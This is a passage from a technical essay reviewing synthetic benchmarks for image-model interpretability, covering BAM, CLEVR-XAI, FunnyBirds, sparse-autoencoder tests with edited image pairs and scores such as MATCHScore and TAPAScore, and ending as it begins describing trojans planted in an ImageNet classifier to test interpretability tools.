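- Model contrast is the average attribution on the object for the object classifier minus the same average for the scene classifier. A map of zeros would look good if the score only required low attribution for the scene classifier, but here it gets zero.
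- Input dependence uses only the scene classifier. It is the share of pictures in which the pasted object gets less attribution than the piece of scene it covers. Random regions get about 50%.
- Input independence starts from a patch that looks like a dog, which an optimiser adjusts until adding it barely changes the classifier's outputs. The score is the share of pictures in which the patch changes the region's attribution by less than 10%.

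Grad-CAM did well on all three tests. Plain gradients did well on the last two but showed little contrast between the two classifiers. Guided backpropagation highlighted the dog's edges even when the dog mattered little. On the third test, most methods other than Grad-CAM and plain gradients gave the ineffective dog much more attribution in over 80% of pictures. This result is hard to interpret because the optimiser only makes the patch's total effect close to zero, and some of its pixels may raise the output while others lower it. Yang and Kim kept only positive attributions, so even a faithful map could highlight part of such a patch.

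BAM also shows why a designer has to measure importance rather than infer it from the design. Yang and Kim trained ten more scene classifiers, with a dog in every picture of one scene class, then two, and so on up to all ten. A dog is less useful for identifying the scene when more classes have one, so its importance should decline gradually. They measured it by removing the dog from pictures of bamboo forests, a class that always had one in training. Accuracy fell by 14 to 21 points for the first six classifiers and by at most 2 points for the last four. The dog's importance dropped in one step between the sixth and seventh classifiers, so a benchmark that took its ground truth from the training frequencies would have marked correct maps wrong.

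### Questions about rendered shapes

In BAM, each picture has one large object. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020)uses scenes with 3 to 10 rendered solids on a grey surface, plus a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The question determines which object is relevant, so two questions about one picture should produce different maps. The renderer also produces an exact mask of each object.

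CLEVR-XAI has 10,000 pictures, 39,761 simple questions, each about a single object, and 100,000 complex questions that involve counting, comparison or spatial relations. For complex questions, which objects are relevant depends on the definition. If a question asks how many things are the same size as the brown sphere, the mask of relevant objects could contain only the sphere, the sphere and the things that match it, or every object selected at any step of the question. Arras and colleagues provide all three versions.

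Their main score is mass accuracy, the share of a map's total attribution that falls inside the mask $G$:

$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{p \in G} R_p}{\sum_{p} R_p}$$

Here $R_p$ is the attribution of pixel $p$, with negative values removed. Unlike intersection over union, mass accuracy doesn't penalise a map for covering only the part of the object that the model uses. Its chance level is low for small solids.

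The model was a Relation Network, which compares pairs of positions in the picture in light of the question, and it answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) produced the best maps. It passes the output score back through the network and divides it at each layer according to what each unit contributed. Its mean mass accuracy was 0.85, compared with 0.71 for Integrated Gradients and 0.49 for plain gradients. Grad-CAM was one of the two worst of the ten methods.

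These are best-case figures, because Arras and colleagues tuned each method on the benchmark. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 when its starting image had the average colour of the training pictures, but only 0.27 with the usual black image. The method scales each pixel's score by its difference from the starting image, so a starting colour close to the surface's grey almost removes the background from the map. Natural photographs rarely have a uniform background, so the same setting would help less there.

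CLEVR-XAI also assumes that the model uses the object in the mask. Arras and colleagues tested this with questions about colour, whose answer is visible only on the object. If the model looked elsewhere for other kinds of question, the maps should match the mask better on colour questions. The three best methods scored at most 0.02 higher on them. This is reasonable evidence for the assumption, but it is somewhat circular because it relies on the maps being tested. It also doesn't show whether the model uses other objects as well. To find the tiny cyan sphere, a network may need to rule out the large one. The best methods put over 90% of their attribution on objects in the scene, so much of what falls outside the mask is on other objects, and some of that attribution may be correct.

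### Textures as a test of concept methods

A mask can't show whether a model relies on an object's shape or its texture. To test methods meant to distinguish the two, Pfau, Young and colleagues replaced the fabric in small pictures of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset with patterns (*Robust Semantic Interpretability*, 2021). In the training set, all T-shirts have spirals, all other shirts have zigzags, and the remaining classes have dots or stripes.

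To find out how much zigzags matter for one T-shirt, Pfau and colleagues blend its spirals 10% of the way towards zigzags, keep its shape the same, and record how much the classifier's T-shirt output changes. This change is the ground truth. A concept method has to predict it for each picture from the model's activations, without seeing the blended version.

They compared TCAV with their own variant, RCAV. Where TCAV uses only a derivative along the concept vector $v$, RCAV takes a step of real size $\alpha$ and runs the rest of the network, $g$, on the result:

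$$s = g(a + \alpha v) - g(a)$$

where $a$ is the picture's activations and $v$ has length 1. Given two pictures, RCAV correctly identified the more sensitive one 64% of the time and TCAV 53%, where guessing gives 50%. The comparison is a little harsh on TCAV, which was meant to describe a whole class and not single pictures. But 64% is not impressive either, on a task where the texture is almost the only thing that changes.

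Pfau and colleagues also ran a control with concepts that should not matter, such as colour for the ImageNet class "apron". All of these concepts came out as important under TCAV's significance test. None did under RCAV's test, which compares the concept vector with vectors fitted to shuffled labels, after correction for multiple tests. The control is useful but weaker than the blended textures, because it relies on the intuition that colour is irrelevant to aprons, and nobody checked whether this holds for the network.

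### Birds with removable parts

In *FunnyBirds* (2023), Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth drew birds whose parts they could remove one at a time. They modelled 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings, which allow 2,592 combinations, and picked 50 at random as species. The renderer attaches the parts to a neutral body and varies the viewpoint, lighting and background objects. The dataset has 50,000 training pictures and 500 test pictures. A human expert identified 97.4% of the test birds.

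To measure how much the beak matters, the renderer draws the same scene without it. If $f$ is the classifier's score for the species, the importance of part $p$ in picture $x$ is the drop

$$I_p = f(x) - f(x_{-p})$$

where $x_{-p}$ is the picture without the part. A classifier that had only seen complete birds might react to the oddness of a bird without a beak, so half the training pictures have parts removed at random. When the remaining parts fit several species, the training label is divided equally among them. The drawback is that every network needs this special training. FunnyBirds can test Grad-CAM on a network trained for the purpose, but it can't score an explanation of CLIP or DINOv2 as people actually use them.

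Hesse and colleagues then convert each explanation into one number per part. For an attribution map, they add up the attribution inside the part's outline, widened slightly to include the edge. ProtoPNet is a classifier that compares patches of the picture with stored patches from training pictures, called prototypes, and its explanation consists of the best matches. For each match that covers a part, they multiply the match's similarity by its weight for the species, then add up the results to get the part's number. LIME's output in this test only marks regions as important or unimportant, so it gives a set of important parts but no ranking.

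The part numbers feed three groups of scores:

- Completeness tests the set of parts that the explanation marks as important. Keeping only these parts should preserve the prediction, removing them should change it, and the set should contain enough parts to identify the species. Marking parts that don't matter costs points.
- Correctness compares the explanation's ranking of the parts with the measured drops. It is $(1+\rho)/2$, where $\rho$ is the average rank correlation, so a random ranking scores about 0.5.
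- Contrastivity asks for maps for two other species that share different parts with the bird. Each map should favour the parts of its own species. Chance is again about 0.5.

### Two parts that do the same job

The correctness score is calculated by removing one part at a time, which understates the importance of redundant parts. Suppose a classifier recognises a species by its beak, tail and wings. It adds 6 to the species score if it detects the right beak or the right tail, with no bonus for both, and 2 if it detects the right wings.

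| Parts in the picture | Species score |
|---|---|
| Beak, tail and wings | 8 |
| Tail and wings | 8 |
| Beak and wings | 8 |
| Beak and tail | 6 |
| Wings only | 2 |

Removing only the beak or only the tail doesn't change the score, because the other part is still there. So the measured importance is 0 for each of them and 2 for the wings. But removing the beak and tail together lowers the score by 6 points, three times as much as removing the wings.

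An exact SHAP explanation averages each part's effect over all the orders in which the parts could be removed. Removing the beak lowers the classifier's output by 6 if the tail is already gone and by nothing if it is still there, so the beak gets 3. The tail also gets 3 and the wings get 2. These values are a sensible account of the classifier, but they rank the parts in exactly the reverse of the measured order. The rank correlation is therefore −1 and the correctness score is 0, the worst possible, while an explanation that mentions only the wings scores a perfect 1.

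Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the measurement assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately. They consider this acceptable because most methods give one number per feature anyway. But redundancy is probably common in FunnyBirds. Only 50 of 2,592 combinations are used, so a few parts are often enough to identify a species, and training on incomplete birds teaches the network to rely on the parts that remain.

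Measuring every combination directly would take little compute. Five parts have 32 combinations, so the 500 test birds need only 16,000 pictures. A benchmark could run the network on all of them and score explanations by how well they predict the outputs. It would also show how much a heatmap has to leave out, since giving each part a single number cannot reproduce the table above exactly.

One of the completeness tests has a related weakness, because it accepts any set of parts that would be enough to identify the species. If the beak and the tail each suffice but the network only learned to use the tail, a map that highlights the beak still gets full marks. The two tests that keep or delete the marked parts and rerun the network do catch this error, so they are more trustworthy.

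### What the 24 combinations showed

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and method. For 18 of these, they applied six methods to each of three networks: VGG16 (an older convolutional network), ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The table gives the average of the completeness, correctness and contrastivity scores for five of the six methods.

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
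|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute values | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| RISE | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gradient times input | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

The sixth method, LIME, averages about 0.3 on every network, but only because it doesn't rank parts and the missing scores count as zero. Its completeness was between 0.86 and 0.91, about as good as Integrated Gradients'. Missing scores also lower the average for attention rollout, which combines a transformer's attention weights across layers. It can't produce separate maps for separate species, so its contrastivity counts as zero and its average is 0.52. A shared benchmark should leave such entries blank and exclude them from the average.

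The remaining combinations use methods made for a particular network. BagNet, a classifier that scores small patches separately and adds up the results, had the highest average of any combination, 0.90. Its explanation is close to its actual computation, so a valid benchmark should give it a high score. A version of LRP adapted to transformers reached 0.86. ProtoPNet got 0.48, and its correctness of 0.24 means its ranking of parts tended to run opposite to the measured one. Of 1,000 ProtoPNet matches, only 510 shared a bird part with their prototype, and about a quarter of the patches in the test pictures touched no bird part.

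Small differences in the table mean little. When Hesse and colleagues retrained the networks and repeated the test for two of the methods, the average moved by up to 0.039, with the largest changes on the transformer. Grad-CAM's fall from 0.86 to 0.66 is much larger. Its contrastivity on the transformer was 0.48, so its maps for different species distinguished those species' parts no better than chance.

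Correctness was the weakest area. Integrated Gradients scored 0.59 on ResNet-50, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.18, and the highest score was 0.79, for RISE on the transformer. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the methods can find important parts but not rank them, or that a heatmap is too simple a description of the network. Redundant parts may also be responsible, since they would lower the scores of correct explanations. The published scores aren't enough to distinguish these causes, but the network's outputs on the 32 combinations of parts per bird could be.

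### Collages for sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need a different test because they don't explain a particular output. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) made twelve sets of collages, each with its own theme, such as gems, birds or watches. An image generator produced 9 to 20 distinct objects for each set, and each collage shows four of them. A vision model turns each collage into one activation vector. The SAE has as many latents as the set has objects, and it trains on 2,000 of these vectors. Ideally, each object gets its own latent.

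They call this the soft identifiability benchmark. Identifiability is the question of whether a method can recover the true factors behind its data, and known theorems say that an autoencoder has no guarantee of doing so unless its built-in assumptions suit the data. For object $j$, the score searches for the latent $i$ and threshold $\lambda$ that best predict whether the object is present:

$$\text{accuracy}_j = \max_{i,\lambda} P\big[(z_i > \lambda) = y_j\big]$$

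Here $z_i$ is the latent's activation and $y_j$ records whether the object is in the collage.

On DINOv2 activations, a standard TopK SAE, which keeps only its few strongest latents, averaged 0.81, while the new method, A-SAE, averaged 0.95. A-SAE requires each latent's direction to be a weighted average of real activations, so that no direction is far from the data. Results on the three other vision models were similar.

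The score of 0.81 is less good than it sounds, because a latent that never activates can also score high. Each collage contains four of $c$ objects, so such a latent has an accuracy of about $1 - 4/c$, which is 0.56 with 9 objects and 0.80 with 20. The search over thresholds includes one that the latent never exceeds, so no method can score much below this. K-means clustering averaged between 0.76 and 0.77 on all four models, which may be close to the minimum. A benchmark should rescale the accuracy so that a latent that never activates gets zero. With 20 objects, a raw score of 0.85 would then become $(0.85 - 0.80)/(1 - 0.80) = 0.25$. The scoring formula also lets one latent count for two objects, although each object should have its own.

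A vision model may not represent a collage's objects separately, so a low score could reflect the vision model rather than the interpretability method. A-SAE identified the objects from the same activations with high accuracy, so the activations contained the information and the other methods failed to separate it. For any new vision model, a classifier trained on the true labels would test whether the activations contain this information. The test is still easier than normal use in one respect, because nobody knows the right number of latents for natural photographs.

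### Whether rankings carry over

Yang and Kim say a method that does well on BAM may still fail on natural images, but they argue that one that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones too. Results on the other benchmarks make that argument doubtful. Grad-CAM was among the best methods on BAM and among the worst on CLEVR-XAI. In the FunnyBirds table it comes first, third or fourth, depending on the network. Because a method's rank can change between sets of simple pictures, and even between networks on the same pictures, there is little reason to expect it to hold for photographs in general.

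Some of these reversals have plausible causes. BAM's objects are a third to a half the size of the scene, so a coarse map can cover them well, while many CLEVR solids are small. The network also matters, because Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients loses nothing in BAM's ResNet-50s, where the gradients are the same at every position, but can lose information in a Relation Network. The averaging can't be the full explanation, since Grad-CAM did better on VGG16 than on ResNet-50 in FunnyBirds. Still, these causes suggest that results transfer better between similar networks and object sizes than between arbitrary ones.

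There is some evidence that results from synthetic scenes transfer to real images. Hesse and colleagues also tried birds with textured parts on real backgrounds and report that their results hardly changed. They say their findings seem to carry over to real data more broadly, but they base this mostly on agreement with earlier work, such as a human study that also found ProtoPNet's matches unconvincing. Pfau and colleagues repeated their comparison of RCAV and TCAV on microscope images of lymph nodes, after raising the contrast of the cancerous tissue in training. RCAV again beat TCAV, by 92% to 45%.

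More recently, Fel and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from ImageNet's ordinary photographs and scored how well the latents matched the directions that a classifier's last layer uses for its classes, where 1 is a perfect match. On ResNet-50, the TopK SAE scored between 0.23 and 0.33, depending on dictionary size, and A-SAE scored about 0.6. A-SAE also scored higher on a vision transformer, but by a smaller margin. A-SAE therefore did better on both collages and photographs, though both tests come from the people who designed it, and a class direction is a narrower target than a concept.

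A stronger test would rank about ten methods on the same architecture, once using drawn birds and once using photographs with a known answer, and compute the correlation between the two rankings. Unless such a test finds a high correlation, a benchmark should report synthetic scores separately for each architecture and use them to find specific faults, such as maps that stay the same whichever species they are supposed to explain. Hesse and colleagues recommend running FunnyBirds alongside tests on natural images.

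## Image pairs that differ in one attribute

An SAE latent that correlates with the label "yellow wing" may respond to yellow wings, to goldfinches, or to the thistles that goldfinches feed on, because these often appear in the same photographs.

Changing only a bird's wings in an image separates a latent for yellow wings from one for goldfinches or thistles. If the wings turn brown while the bird, its pose and the background stay the same, the yellow-wing latent should switch off and the others should stay on. FunnyBirds already allows such changes to its drawn birds, but only for networks with special training. Image generators can now edit realistic pictures in much the same way, so a benchmark can test CLIP or a CUB classifier without special training, although some of the edits go wrong.

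### Birds with one substituted attribute

*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) tests whether concept bottleneck models recognise concepts in new combinations. For example, a Blue Jay normally has a blue crown. A model that has learned what a yellow crown looks like should also detect one when it appears on a Blue Jay, but a model that has only learned which concepts go with which species will predict the usual blue.

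Such a picture is hard to generate, because a generator that receives the prompt "Blue Jay with a yellow crown" tends to draw an ordinary Blue Jay. Bader and colleagues therefore generate two pictures in parallel, one from that prompt and one from an easier prompt for any bird with a yellow crown. Their generator, FLUX.1-dev, starts from random noise and removes a little predicted noise at each step. Both pictures start from the same noise, and at each position $i$ the method mixes the prediction $\epsilon$ for the Blue Jay with the prediction $\epsilon'$ for the other bird:

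$$\bar\epsilon_i = \begin{cases} (\epsilon_i + \epsilon'_i)/2 & \text{if } |\epsilon_i - \epsilon'_i| \le q \\ \epsilon_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $q$ starts high enough to average everything, then falls until nothing is averaged. The pictures therefore start out alike and finish separately. By the end, the Blue Jay usually has its yellow crown, and the second picture is discarded.

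The dataset covers 33 species that FLUX draws reliably. For each combination of a species and a new attribute, Bader and colleagues generated 500 pictures and kept the 50 in which a question-answering model was most confident of seeing the attribute. After people checked samples, the team dropped any attributes or combinations that failed, which left 768 combinations and 38,400 pictures. The filter favours attributes that at least one model recognises easily, so a bottleneck model's failures are unlikely to be caused by edits that can't be seen.

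SUB measures how often a model reports the new attribute and how often it correctly stops reporting the old one. The table also gives the mean of the two scores, because a model that always outputs "absent" gets 0% on the first and 100% on the second.

| Model | Reports the new attribute | Drops the old attribute | Mean | Concept accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, two stages trained separately | 40.8% | 51.6% | 46% | 96.7% |
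| CBM, trained jointly | 34.3% | 54.0% | 44% | 96.9% |
| CBM, one network per concept | 0.4% | 100.0% | 50% | 79.4% |
| CEM | 45.7% | 87.2% | 66% | 81.3% |
| People | 94.0% | 96.8% | 95% | – |

Six more CBMs, trained on labels for each photograph or on the annotators' confidence ratings, each averaged between 47% and 53%. Random guessing would average 50%, so only the CEM did clearly better than chance.

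Bader and colleagues conclude that the models infer concepts from the species. I think this is probably only part of the explanation, because a model that recognised the Blue Jay and predicted its usual concepts would get close to 0% on both scores, not 41% and 52%. Some models may have mistaken the altered bird for another species, or they may be less accurate on generated images in general. Testing the same models on generated birds with their ordinary attributes would help distinguish these explanations.

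CLIP and similar models did better but not well. The best of six picked the new attribute from a list of alternatives 46.8% of the time, compared with 9.3% by chance. All six picked the old attribute, which was no longer in the image, about two to three times as often as chance.

### Editing real photographs

Each image in SUB shows a newly generated bird, with no "before" image to compare it to, so nobody can check whether a particular latent changed when the crown did. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) made before-and-after pairs by editing photographs.

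The synCUB dataset starts from CUB photographs of the 33 bird species in SUB. The image editor Flux2 receives a photograph to change, a reference photograph that shows the desired attribute, and an instruction to change nothing else. Each edit therefore removes one attribute and adds another, as when a solid breast becomes spotted.

For synCOCO, they used COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object. They only removed objects, because adding them would often produce absurd scenes, such as a car where a table had stood. In each photograph, they chose the kind of object with the fewest instances, or the largest of these if there was a tie, and had Flux2 remove every instance.

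They then trained a classifier on the original photographs and used it to flag pairs where it got the changed attribute wrong in either image. It flagged 54% of the synCUB pairs and 72% of the synCOCO pairs. The reviewers removed only 130 of the 3,063 synCUB pairs, leaving 2,933, so by their standard most of the synCUB flags were false alarms. For synCOCO, the reviewers checked every pair in the final set. They rejected 36% of the pairs that the classifier had not flagged, mostly because part of the object was still there. They kept 2,534 of the 9,000 generated pairs, none of them with a computer mouse.

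Klotz and colleagues also repeated the review on 300 pairs from each dataset without knowing which ones had been flagged. On synCUB, reviewers rejected 20.7% of the flagged pairs and 10.7% of the unflagged pairs. The first review covered only flagged pairs, so roughly a tenth of the unflagged pairs still in the dataset are probably bad. The 20.7% is more worrying, because the first review removed only 130 flagged pairs, or about 8%. The reviewers seem to have been stricter the second time, so a shared benchmark would need a written standard and a measure of how often reviewers agree.

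### Matching latents to labels

The latents for "spotted breast" must be found before anyone can test whether they respond to an edit. Klotz and colleagues find them using the original photographs. They count a latent as on when its activation is above zero, then compare the photographs where it is on with those labeled "spotted breast".

Precision $P$ is the share of the latent's pictures that have the label, and recall $R$ is the share of the labelled pictures where the latent is on. The F-score combines them:

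$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

With $\beta = 1$ this is F1, which weights the two equally. With $\beta = 0.5$ precision counts for more.

The simplest approach gives each attribute the one latent with the highest F1. This works badly if the SAE has split the attribute over several latents. Suppose there are eight pictures and the concept is present in pictures 1 to 4:

| Latent | On in pictures | Precision | Recall | F1 | F0.5 |
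|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| B | 3, 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

F1 picks C, which misses picture 4 and is wrongly on in picture 5. But A and B together match the concept exactly.

Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit (FBMP) finds such groups:

1. Pick the latent with the highest F-score against the labelled pictures that are still unexplained.
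2. Add it to the group, which counts as on whenever any of its latents is on.
3. If this doesn't raise the group's F1 against the full set of labels, leave the latent out and stop.
4. Otherwise, cross off the labelled pictures that the latent explains and repeat, up to a maximum of $k$ latents.

With F0.5, A and B tie, and FBMP picks A and crosses off pictures 1 and 2. B now perfectly matches the remaining pictures, 3 and 4, and adding it raises the group's F1 from 0.67 to 1.

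Selecting by F1 instead would pick C first and then add B. The resulting group is on in pictures 1 to 5 and has an F1 of 0.89. It should be off in picture 5, but adding more latents can't fix that, because a new latent can turn a group on but never off. Missed pictures are easier to fix by adding latents, so it helps to favour precision. Klotz and colleagues recommend F0.5, which gives precision more weight than recall, with at most three latents.

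The matching score averages the result over all $A$ attributes:

$$\text{MATCHScore} = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{a=1}^{A} F_1\Big(y_a,\ \bigvee_{l \in S_a} z_l\Big)$$

Here $y_a$ lists which pictures have attribute $a$, $S_a$ is its group of latents, $z_l$ lists where latent $l$ is on, and $\bigvee$ means "at least one". A larger dictionary is more likely to match an attribute by chance, and even an untrained SAE with random weights scores higher as it grows. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE when they compare dictionary sizes.

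A linear classifier trained on the labels gives a natural maximum score, as it would for the collages. All the SAEs that Klotz and colleagues trained on CLIP scored well below such classifiers on CUB, so a few latents did not capture much of the information in the activations. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) normalises a single latent's F1 by what a linear classifier can decode. A benchmark could do the same for groups of latents.

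### Measuring the response to an edit

The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score, or TAPAScore, uses the groups found by matching. Take an edit that changes a solid breast to a spotted one. Let $I_{\text{add}}$ be the latents matched to "spotted breast" and $I_{\text{rem}}$ those matched to "solid breast". With $z_i$ equal to 1 or 0 for a latent that is on or off before the edit, and $\hat z_i$ for the same latent afterwards, the responses are

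$$\delta_{\text{add}} = \max_{i \in I_{\text{add}}} \hat z_i - \max_{i \in I_{\text{add}}} z_i, \qquad \delta_{\text{rem}} = \max_{i \in I_{\text{rem}}} \hat z_i - \max_{i \in I_{\text{rem}}} z_i$$

and the score is the difference between their averages over all pairs:

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

If the "spotted" group switches on and the "solid" group switches off, then $\delta_{\text{add}} = 1$ and $\delta_{\text{rem}} = -1$, and the pair contributes 2. If both groups instead track the species, neither changes and the pair contributes 0. In synCOCO nothing is added, so $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is set to 0 and the maximum score is 1. Raw scores on the two datasets are therefore not comparable.

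Using the maximum makes removals harder to pass for larger groups, because every latent has to turn off. If two of the latents for "car" respond to cars and the third responds to roads, removing the car leaves the third latent active, and the group scores zero. That seems right for a test of the whole group, though it gives no credit for the two latents that do respond to cars.

A high score could also come from latents that switch at the slightest disturbance. To check for this, Klotz and colleagues measured how often an edit switched the latent groups for attributes it should not affect. The average rate was 0.12 on synCOCO and 0.21 on synCUB. They call these rates low, but 0.21 means that about one in five of these groups switched on or off. Some of these switches are legitimate, since "yellow crown" and "yellow throat" may share a latent for yellow. Others could occur because the editor,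 Flux2, redraws the whole picture. Asking Flux2 to reproduce the photograph unchanged would show how many switches this causes.

### Scores that an untrained SAE can match

Most work on vision SAEs uses scores that don't require edits and often don't require labels. Klotz and colleagues compared their own two scores with three of these.

The monosemanticity score (MS) comes from Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. A latent is monosemantic if it responds to a single concept, and MS estimates this from how similar the pictures that activate it are. For each pair of pictures $n$ and $m$, a separate image encoder, usually DINOv2, gives the cosine similarity $s_{nm}$ of their embeddings. The latent's activations are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, written $\tilde a_n$, and serve as weights:

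$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}$$

Pach and colleagues' printed formula for MS divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight, but they can't have computed their results this way. Under that formula, a latent fully active on 10 of 1,000 pictures, with similarities of 0.8 among the ten, would score 0.00007, whereas they report latents with scores of 0.9 and above. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) explicitly makes the weights sum to 1 in its extension of MS, and a standard benchmark should too.

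MS matches human judgment to some extent. When people compared the top pictures for two latents, they chose the set with the higher MS as more alike in 79% of cases, and in 93.5% of cases where the scores were far apart.

*Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) introduced the feature monosemanticity score (FMS) for language models. The score needs labels because it trains a classifier to predict a concept from the latents, then measures how the classifier's performance changes as latents are removed or added. If one latent carries the concept, removing it should cause most of the drop in performance.

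CKNNA (centered kernel nearest-neighbour alignment) tests whether images that are close together in the model's activations are also close together in the SAE's latents. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) uses it to measure how well an SAE preserves the structure of those activations, which is not quite the same as how interpretable the SAE is.

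Klotz and colleagues checked the scores by computing each one for trained SAEs on CLIP, an untrained SAE, and random activations. A score that measures interpretability should be clearly higher for the trained SAEs.

| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| MATCHScore | Dropped clearly for untrained and random on both datasets |
| TAPAScore | Dropped to nearly zero for both on both datasets |
| MS | Changed little on either dataset |
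| FMS | Changed little on CUB, but did separate them on COCO |
| CKNNA | Dropped for random activations, but was higher for the untrained SAE than for trained ones |

The CKNNA result makes sense because a random projection tends to keep nearby points near each other, while training for sparse latents may disturb those neighbourhoods. An SAE developer who optimised CKNNA could end up choosing an untrained SAE over a trained one.

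The result for MS needs more careful interpretation because Klotz and colleagues averaged it over all latents, though they acknowledge that it was designed for single ones. MATCHScore uses only the best latents for each attribute, so an SAE with a few hundred excellent latents and thousands of poor ones would look much better on MATCHScore than on average MS. A fairer comparison would also include results for only the latents with the highest MS.

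By contrast, *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) found that active SAE latents had a much higher MS than the same latents after the embeddings were shuffled among the pictures. Shuffling is an easier control to beat than an untrained SAE, since even a random direction in the activations picks out somewhat similar pictures. But this difference in controls doesn't explain why Klotz and colleagues found that MS barely distinguished trained SAEs from random activations. The data may matter, since every picture in CUB is of a bird, and so may the encoder.

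The encoder affects the level of MS. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) found that the average similarity between two pictures was 0.52 for CLIP and 0.07 for DINOv3. A latent that activates at random scores about this average, so an MS of 0.5 is about chance level with CLIP but a good score with DINOv3. The paper proposes a score that doesn't need an encoder. It takes the pictures that activate a latent and measures how many other active latents they share. This score tracked MS closely on DINOv3, but it should also be tested on the untrained SAE before anyone adopts it.

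This check is a minimum requirement. Passing it shows that MATCHScore and TAPAScore can distinguish a trained SAE from noise, but not that they rank two trained SAEs correctly.

### Larger dictionaries

Klotz and colleagues compared four types of trained SAEs, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 latents. They set TopK to keep 32 latents active per picture. BatchTopK applies that limit on average over a batch, JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries from small to large.

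The two scores disagreed most clearly for TopK on CLIP activations of CUB. Its matching score, after subtracting the untrained SAE's, rose with dictionary size up to 2,048 latents, while its TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. One possible reason is that a large dictionary has room for latents that each respond to one species. Together, the latents for species with spotted breasts can match "spotted breast" well on real photographs but fail to respond when an editor adds spots to a bird of another species.

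On CUB, both scores peaked at moderate sizes for BatchTopK and Matryoshka, while JumpReLU's TAPAScore stayed roughly level. On COCO, matching improved with size for every type and then levelled off. TAPAScore eventually fell for every type except Matryoshka, which had lower scores overall.

Across the 24 combinations of type and size, the matching score and TAPAScore correlated positively on synCUB, most strongly when FBMP used F0.5 for selection. On synCOCO, the correlation was near zero for FBMP and negative for single latents. So a benchmark can't replace edited pairs with the matching score, even though matching takes fewer resources.

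Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes. I would treat that as advice for small datasets and CLIP. The decline was milder with DINOv2, and Matryoshka's TAPAScore on synCUB was highest at the largest sizes. The SAEs for CUB were also trained on fewer than 12,000 photographs. For BatchTopK and Matryoshka, even the reconstruction error on test pictures grew with dictionary size, which is a sign of overfitting. An SAE trained on ImageNet might have a different best size.

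### What edited pairs leave open

Every TAPAScore depends on how latents are matched to attributes, and that matching depends on labels, which have known errors in CUB. One group of latents matched to "orange upperparts" was most active on birds with orange underparts. The group seems to respond to orange plumage anywhere, so the label was too specific. A single latent matched to "sports ball" in COCO was most active on tennis scenes, including one with no visible ball. Edited pairs are good at exposing this second kind of error, because a latent that responds to the scene should stay active when the ball is removed, but they can't fix a bad match.

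CLIP's activations may also barely change when a bird's crown turns yellow, and SUB gives some reason to expect this. Klotz and colleagues therefore test the linear classifiers on the same edits, which gives each SAE a ceiling for its TAPAScore as well as its matching score.

Some attributes can't be changed without changing others. A bird's crown is part of its head, so making the crown yellow may also make "yellow head" true. If the labels treat these as separate attributes, the answer key will list only one of the two changes. Removing an umbrella leaves a person with a raised, empty hand, and a latent may activate because that pose is unusual. For such cases, a benchmark could list the attributes that have to change together and score them as a set, or leave the pair out.

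Finally, a latent that follows an edit may still have no effect on the model's output, like the "lamp" unit in Network Dissection. Pach and colleagues tested for an effect in LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP. They gave it a blank white picture, asked for a love poem, and set a "pencil" latent to higher and higher values. The poem picked up attributes of pencils and eventually was only about pencils. This shows that raising the latent can change the output, but not how much the latent contributes when LLaVA processes an ordinary photograph of a pencil.

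## Networks with a known mechanism

Renderers and image editors let researchers control exactly what is in a picture, but researchers still have to measure whether a network uses it. They can instead choose part of the network's mechanism in advance. For example, they can train a classifier to output "bullfrog" whenever a smiley face appears, or build a network whose internal steps follow a written program, and then check whether an interpretability method identifies the mechanism they chose.

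Training a model on a planted trigger determines which part of the input causes an output, but not which neurons carry the signal. This is enough to test attribution maps and concept methods, but testing circuits also requires a network whose internals are known.

### Triggers planted in an ImageNet classifier

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted twelve trojans in a ResNet-50. A trojan is a deliberate fault that makes a network give a chosen wrong output when a particular trigger is present. They trained the network for two epochs on ImageNet data in which a small share of the pictures had a trigger and the wrong label. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 2.9 percentage points.

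| Type | Trigger | Example | How often the trigger works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small image pasted anywhere in the picture | Smiley face → "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style | A texture applied to the whole picture | Jaguar fur → "vizsla", a breed of dog | 82–100% |
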